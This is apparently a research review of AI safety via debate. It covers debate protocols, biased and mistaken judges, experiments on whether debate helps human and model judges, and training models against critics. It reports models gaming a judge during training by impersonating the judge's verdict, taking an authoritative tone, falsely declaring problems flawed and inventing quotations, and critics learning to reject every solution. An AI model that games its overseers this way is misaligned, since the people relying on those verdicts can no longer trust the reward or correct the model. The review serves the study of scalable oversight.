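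The protocol works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims don't change the conclusion. In the example with 1,000 ranges, an honest estimator who knows that one assertion is false, but not which, would give each a probability of 0.999. The conclusion depends entirely on the difference between 0.999 and 1, which is so small that a judge who checked a few of the assertions could hardly tell a good estimate from a bad one.

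Li and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. It also ensures only that every dishonest strategy has some counter-strategy that beats it, and which one works may depend on the opponent's strategy in complicated ways, which could make the debaters harder to train.

Their own protocol, from October 2026, covers the same class of problems but removes both weaknesses:

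1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend it in the same way.
4. After a set number of levels, a person judges the sub-claim that is left.

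In their example, a conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding a lie. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single error would overturn it, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50. The sensitivity check rules out arguments like that.

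Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number *ρ*, called fractional block sensitivity. Bob can guarantee himself a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false sub-claim. The value of *ρ* is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50. If a conclusion needs all *n* sub-claims to be true, *ρ* equals *n*.

Over *d* levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch a false claim about 99% of the time, using 300 human judgments instead of the 970,299 needed to check everything. Bob needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which sub-claim is false. An honest Alice always wins if she can find a stable argument and answer her own sub-claims correctly.

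However, the stability requirement excludes a lot of good reasoning. A long mathematical proof of the ordinary kind is highly sensitive to error, because one false step can ruin the result. Li and colleagues reply that people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. That is reasonable for the social science in their example, but less so for a proof or a computer program, where a single error often matters.

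They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. For arguments of sensitivity *ρ* and depth *d*, the number of judgments any such protocol needs grows in proportion to *ρ*^*d*. The obfuscated arguments problem is therefore solved only for stable arguments. To handle less stable ones, researchers would have to assume something more about how people judge.

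### Judges with blind spots

All these guarantees depend on the judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. Even a perfect protocol will reproduce any mistakes people make about the simple claims at the end of a debate.

Even occasional random errors by the judge can make an honest debater look dishonest. If the judge in the 300 repeated debates is wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one, so a single loss no longer shows that she lied. Zhang and colleagues find the same trade-off in their model, in which a person checks the claims of one language model. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

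A judge's random errors tend to average out over many debates, but its systematic errors don't. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots, which are claims it consistently gets wrong. Suppose a liar can choose among 100 lines of argument, and each has an independent 1% chance of ending in a blind spot. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. An honest opponent can also steer the argument, so the liar won't always reach a blind spot, but a low average error rate still offers less protection than it seems to. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, see a basic tension in debate because it rewards models for persuading the judge.

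Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They thought debate would work if judges were above some threshold of ability, but did not know whether people were above it. There is now some evidence that style can sway human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

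Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy, much as Irving and colleagues had earlier suggested a majority vote among randomly chosen judges. Like any majority vote, a jury helps only if its members make different mistakes, and Voudouris warns that it can amplify a bias they share. If a common bias gives each of eleven jurors a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time.

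Juries of language models seem to have this problem. *SLMJury* tested every possible jury of three from the five small models that were best at judging whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the models shared most of their mistakes. These juries judged answers without a debate, and people may differ from one another more than language models do.

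Other remedies are to give more weight to better judges, train judges, or identify and leave out the questions that people can't judge reliably. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests changing the debate protocol, but describes this as only a partial solution. So far, no guarantee for a judge with unknown biases is comparable to the results for a perfect judge.

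### What multi-agent debate lacks

None of this theory applies to ordinary multi-agent debate. In LLM-Debate, agents are not rewarded for exposing each other's mistakes or penalized for going along with a wrong majority, so there is no reason to expect the final answer to have withstood serious criticism.

Multi-agent debate also has no separate judge whose limited ability the protocol must compensate for. The judge in Liang and colleagues' design is not separate, and the debaters take opposing sides because they are instructed to, not because they are rewarded for winning.

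No theorem shows that honesty is the best strategy in multi-agent debate. The mathematical results about it concern how accuracy changes when agents combine their answers. They assume that every agent is trying to be right, so they don't apply to an agent that is trying to mislead the others. Judged debate does have theorems that favor honesty, but they assume debaters that play the game as well as possible, so they don't apply to models that have only been told to argue for one side.

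## Do judges decide better after reading a debate?

Judges usually decide better after a debate if the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. When the judge can see all the evidence, the results are mixed and depend on who argues and who judges. With one exception, the debating models in these experiments were prompted to debate but not trained to win. The results therefore don't show what would happen if training taught models to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

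### Early tests with written arguments

The first experiments found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Hired writers argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and chose up to three short passages as support. The judges had only 90 seconds to look at the text.

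Judges were more accurate when they saw both sides' passages, but adding the arguments did not help further. On about half of the questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and passages, and 71.7% with the story, passages and arguments. The three conditions ranked the same way on the other questions.

Those arguments did not respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and the passages, 72.8% after reading the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

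### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge so that the debaters knew more than the judge did, a design called hidden evidence. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which software checked against the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could either end the debate or continue it for a small points penalty.

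Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar test with models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a program kept the one it rated most persuasive. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table gives judge accuracy in percent.

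| Study | Debaters | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

With human debaters, the 10-point gain had a p-value of .04, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. GPT-4 debated poorly in 2023. It quoted 127 new characters of the story per round, compared with 362 for people, and often repeated itself. It was also less convincing than people when arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were still right 87% of the time when GPT-4 did so, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. Khan and colleagues did find a gain, perhaps because they used a newer model and selected persuasive speeches.

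Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. On this task, at least, being more persuasive helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference.

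Judges' confidence helped identify correct verdicts. When Khan and colleagues kept only human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of those verdicts were right. Judges in the earlier study were often too confident. Under its scoring rule, a judge who gave each answer a probability of 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three formats, partly because they lost points for extra rounds.

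### Finding quotations or checking arguments

These gains may come more from finding the right quotations than from checking arguments. A judge who cannot read the story lacks facts, and each debater has a reason to supply the ones the other leaves out.

The errors fit this explanation. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancy, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of error in debates was a weak case for the right answer, usually because of poorly chosen quotations. Their model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, compared with 76% after a debate.

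Quoting more of the story does not explain the gain, because human debaters revealed less of it on average (3.5%) than human consultants did (5.8%). An opponent may help by choosing better quotations, or because judges can more easily trust a claim that the opponent leaves unchallenged. An experiment could separate these effects by showing judges both sides' quotations without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues came closest to this when they showed judges only the passages, and they found that adding the arguments did not help.

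Finding quotations helps a supervisor who has too much to read, but it helps less when the supervisor has all the material and can't tell whether a proof or a program is correct. The quotations must also come from a trustworthy source. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

### When the judge sees everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions with images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models judged.

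When judges could not see the article, reading a debate made all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than answering alone. All four judges were more accurate with the article itself than with a debate.

On text questions where the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5 (p = .037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than when they answered alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, which knew no more than it did. They also suspect that models have had much more training in answering questions than in judging debates. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

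### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In the same experiments, debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak comparison. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. In a debate with two assigned answers, the judge always hears a case for the correct one.

The model judge in the study by Khan and colleagues came close to that extreme. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a researcher who worked on the 2023 human-debater study, the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Its 54% accuracy therefore reflects its gullibility more than what a careful judge could learn from a single adviser. Michael and colleagues defend the comparison as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

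A fairer comparison is with double consultancy, in which the judge gets both sides but neither side can reply to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the only experiment here that trained models to debate. Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy on both easy and hard questions, but debate's advantage over double consultancy was only 0.3 points on the easy questions and 3.7 on the hard ones.

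Another option is open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. In the tests by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article and 84% of text questions without one, so a judge who always agreed would have been right just as often. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate, in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it.

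However, judges rejected far more wrong answers in open debate than with an open consultant, though they also rejected some right ones. They found the open consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Rejecting wrong answers matters for training because accepting one means rewarding it.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people can also do worse than the model they consult. On difficult two-choice questions, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could talk to it and 73% for those who also read a short argument for each answer. Accepting the model's answer would have worked at least as well, but it would provide no oversight.

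### A critic that can agree

In their May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues did not hide evidence or force models to make false arguments. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and explains why. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The judge can see the problem and the answer from the start. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

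The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests or an exact solution showed whether each answer was right.

The main measure was macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct. Recall is the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies. They combine as

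F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all of them is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because the F1 for "wrong" is zero. A judge who accepts 63 of the right answers and rejects 18 of the 30 wrong ones is 81% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how many points higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. One point is 0.01.

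| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater alone (%) | Judge alone (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

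When the judge was given simpler instructions, the gain for the largest Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points. The clear gains therefore range from about 7 to 16 points. The last two results could be due to chance, but a real gain of less than 3 to 5 points could easily have gone undetected. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before.

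### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues find that a gain requires a critic that is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who reads only the answer. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or only 0.7 points better. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings, including these two.

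The judge must also check the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did so at least 91% of the time when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did so 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% with one, when it mostly summarized the critic's comments instead. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one.

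Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. They may both reflect the models' general ability. Elasky and colleagues call the link between the critic's advantage and the gain a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairings.

The critic's first message produced almost the whole gain. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 was 0.661 when it saw only the answer, 0.692 after the proposer defended it, 0.846 after a single critique and 0.833 after a full debate. In the three successful pairings, the verdicts with and without rebuttals matched 94–99% of the time. On the code problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic produced no significant gain for either Qwen pairing, so extra text alone does not explain the benefit.

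Debate also helped less when the judge was stronger. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the same transcripts, it scored 0.805 with consultancy and 0.837 with debate, a gain of about 3 points. The weaker judge had scored about the same with debate, so the gain was smaller because the stronger judge did better with consultancy.

In online discussion of the study, one researcher objected that its format was closer to a grading system than to adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree and both debaters can win. The team agreed that the format is collaborative and said it also wants to test a competitive version in training. The researcher also worried that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. In response, the team reported balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, which rose by 13 to 14 points in the three successful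 pairings.

The study is better evidence for independent criticism than for competition between debaters. In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well. A supervisor who can't assume the critic is honest needs a judge who can also resist bad criticism, but this experiment did not include critics trying to deceive the judge.

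### People and models judging unfamiliar facts

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested both people and models as judges, without hiding any information from them. The questions were about scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

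The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after judges read a debate (p = .028), while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. When the second question was about a different claim on the same subject, accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance.

The evidence that debate improved people's judgments is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy. Judging by the percentages, there were about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group started 10 points lower, and the groups' final scores differ by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6. After a debate, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

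The models were much more accurate at the start and improved less. The table shows their accuracy in percent when the researchers assigned them no beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | .068 |
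| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but consultancy also lowered its accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). The models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it. In the hidden-evidence test by Khan and colleagues, the model judge could not know the answer in advance. Model and human judges both gained 28 points in that test, though people were more accurate overall.

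### Judges who already have an opinion

Prior beliefs can affect how a judge responds to a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied this using 121 claims about COVID-19 and people with differing views. Carro and colleagues report that the human judges in that study improved less than their own judges did, but the judges in that study also started with higher accuracy.

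Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. These results may partly reflect how models follow conflicting instructions, because the prompt included instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

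In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people read GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then researched online to check the answers. They became more confident in the answers even when they were wrong. Giving some of the participants research questions written by GPT-4 produced no overall advantage.

That experiment did not include a debate, but it shows a risk of telling the judge which answer the model prefers. A debate in which each side is assigned an answer can hide this preference, while the proposer-critic format reveals it from the start.

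### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tested juries, the remedy that Voudouris proposed for judges' blind spots. They regrouped their human judges into juries and counted the votes. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study. Discussion among judges did not help: in the discussion groups, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate but was 62.2% after the judges had discussed it.

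Juries of models gained less from debate. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where some copies were assigned true beliefs and others false ones, voting after a debate did not significantly improve accuracy, and requiring consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. When consensus was not required, a copy that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that was the only one with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time.

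Groups of seven judges, drawn from five different models, improved their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. These judges also had different personas, so the gain might not come from the mix of models. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change the final accuracy of any jury design.

### A wider gap between judge and debaters

A stronger critic can find errors that the judge would miss, but its arguments may also be harder to check. Debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the weakest judge and the judge that matched the debaters both did worse with debate when nothing was hidden from them, which fits this idea. The study by Carro and colleagues fits less well, because its human judges improved despite knowing far less about the subjects than the debaters did.

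Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight would succeed as this gap widens. They measured capability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91% of the available points. They modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. With a 400-point gap between the first overseer and the final system, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in their debate game, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% in three other games. Success rates were lower still for stronger systems. The games have different rules, so these figures don't directly rank the methods.

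## Does training models to debate make them more accurate?

Training a model against a critic can make its answers more accurate, but the gain was only about two percentage points in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, the most detailed test so far. The larger benefit was that accuracy held steady during training, whereas it fell when the model only had to convince a judge. Debate training can still fail, because critics can also learn to fool the judge.

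### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers, then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The score is called a reward. For some mathematics and programming tasks, a program can check the answers and reward only correct ones. No program can reliably check open-ended research or the quality of writing in this way, so developers can use another model's judgment as the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

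Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 mathematics problems right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. If each accepted answer gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.75. If the model improves and gets 80 right, a judge with the same error rates accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which raises the average reward to 0.80. But suppose the model instead learns to write in a way that makes the judge accept 69 of the original 70 right answers and 28 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.97, so training favours the persuasive writing over the better mathematics.

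Debate is meant to make it harder for a model to earn reward by fooling the judge, which is a form of reward hacking. If the judge gives the first model a reward of *r*, a critic that argues against its answer gets 1 − *r*. A trick that fools the judge therefore lowers the critic's reward, so the critic is rewarded for exposing it.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a design that uses the critic only to improve training. Once the model is in use, developers keep its first answer and discard the rest of the debate. It is therefore acceptable for the critic to lie, as long as the first answers get better. The main test is whether the trained model's own answers become more accurate, not whether the judge becomes more accurate.

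### Early experiments

In an early progress report, New York University's Alignment Research Group compared 16 debaters of varying skill in debates with one speech per side, about stories the judge could not see. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. But double consultancy, with models trained without an opponent, gave the same overall accuracy, and accuracy rose with skill in nearly the same way.

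The group also found that an off-the-shelf judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was easy to exploit. Restating the question with the wrong answer at the start and end of a speech raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points. So did ending the speech with a line that imitated the judge's verdict. Both tricks stopped working after the group trained the judge on human judgments of earlier debates.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* extended this to two speeches per side. The researchers had a small Llama 3 model debate copies of itself, sampled two versions of each speech, and trained the model to favour the version that made the judge more confident in its side. The judge was 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

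Debate's lead over double consultancy was small, so most of its advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides. In double consultancy, where the judge scored the two cases separately and the researchers averaged the scores, the judge was right 72% of the time, compared with 68% with one consultant. Replies seem to have contributed little, since the judge did just as well with one-speech debates.

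Training against an opponent may still have discouraged debaters from trying to trick the judge. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants, who trained without an opponent, mostly repeated their earlier quotations. Debaters' win rates with the judge used in training were almost perfectly correlated with their win rates with a different judge model (0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the judge they trained with.

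### Training a stronger model with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether training a model to debate makes it more accurate. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME mathematics competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it.

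Each debate ran as follows:

1. The model, acting as the generator, reasons privately and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the critic. It reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
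4. The generator's reward *r* is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If six verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The generator and the critic share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so each update changes both. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward. The table shows the highest accuracy on held-out problems.

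| Training reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6 |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

Training with true answers shows roughly how much the model could have improved with a perfect reward. Debate achieved about 45% of that improvement ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)).

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate peaked higher, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it assumes that several attempts at the same problem are independent, when they mostly succeed or fail together. The estimate pools four debate runs and three runs without a critic. The comparison with true answers uses a single run, so the 45% is also approximate.

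### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

Without a critic, the model's accuracy rose to a peak and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Comparing the peaks understates this difference, because developers need the true answers to tell when accuracy has peaked. They would use a judge mainly on tasks where they don't have those answers, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

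Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. If the judge accepts *a* right answers and *c* wrong ones, and rejects *b* wrong answers and *d* right ones, then

MCC = (*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

In the invented example, the judge's MCC starts at 0.53. It is still 0.50 after the model improves at mathematics, but only 0.14 after the model learns the trick. The rising reward suggests success in both cases, but the large drop in MCC distinguishes the trick from real improvement.

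In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The model also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

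The generator trained with a critic didn't develop the impersonation habit, though it still skipped steps and occasionally said a problem was flawed. The judge continued to work through the generator's solutions carefully.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value, and used only about half of each batch to train the generator's solutions. A model that changes more slowly takes longer to discover tricks. But matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both roles had largely stopped improving after about 40% of training, so the debate seems to have reached a stable point rather than just progressed slowly. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would help to separate the effect of slower training from the effect of debate.

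Tricks for fooling the judge also carry over easily from one problem to another. The gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it was based on true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model trained on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could learn to fool it on the rest.

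### Why critiques had to be short

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects every solution, right and wrong ones earn the same reward, so the generator has nothing to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar results. At 150 words the critic's writing became more aggressive, with bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, but accuracy remained stable. The researchers believe that debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless designers restrict the debaters in some way.

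A short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. A related test suggests that explaining errors is itself an obstacle. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when its reward was based on the true answers, so it could have the advantage over the judge that Elasky and colleagues link to useful criticism. But it improved slowly when it was rewarded only for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely in response to critiques, or its verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

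Telling the critic to be honest didn't solve the problem either. The usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. Critics given a more adversarial prompt learned to do the same.

The same pressure can override an instruction to give wrong answers. When Kenton and colleagues gave the generator that instruction, training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

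### When a rebuttal helps

To test whether debate could support an even weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. They compared three formats: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and the generator's rebuttal. Judge performance and the model's accuracy held up best with the rebuttal and worst with the solution alone. With the rebuttal, the model was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique.

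In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge. A single critique had already kept that judge's performance stable, so there was less for a rebuttal to fix.

The rebuttal helped even though the arguments were often bad. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator responded with accusations and text in capital letters. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal. Bluffing may have been less effective when the other side could answer, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

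### Critics that learn spurious objections

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, had less reassuring results. Researchers trained the open model Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to the harder problems in MATH, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training with the judge alone and training with true answers, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training continued.

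The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate with two critic turns, it first said the solution looked correct, then condemned it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average, so the model learns to produce more correct solutions. But this difference can disappear as the critic improves, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a length limit.

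Several differences might explain why one experiment found less judge hacking than the other. Kenton and colleagues point to the data. Qwen3-30B could already solve most MATH problems, and the other team capped its reasoning at 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. Their own model still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. They also used stronger models and updated all the weights.

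The length of the critiques may also matter, since a critic with 768 tokens per turn can write several times as much as one with 150 words. The concurrent experiment also used only one random seed, and when Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, debate had no clear advantage over training with the judge alone. That judge was almost perfect at the start, so a critic had little to add.

Rewards designed to match a theory may still leave incentives misaligned. Guan and Hou report this in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained models on a version of prover-estimator debate with rewards carefully designed to fit the theory's assumptions.

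### Does the critic need training?

Training the critic causes many of these problems, so it matters whether just prompting one would work as well. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results.

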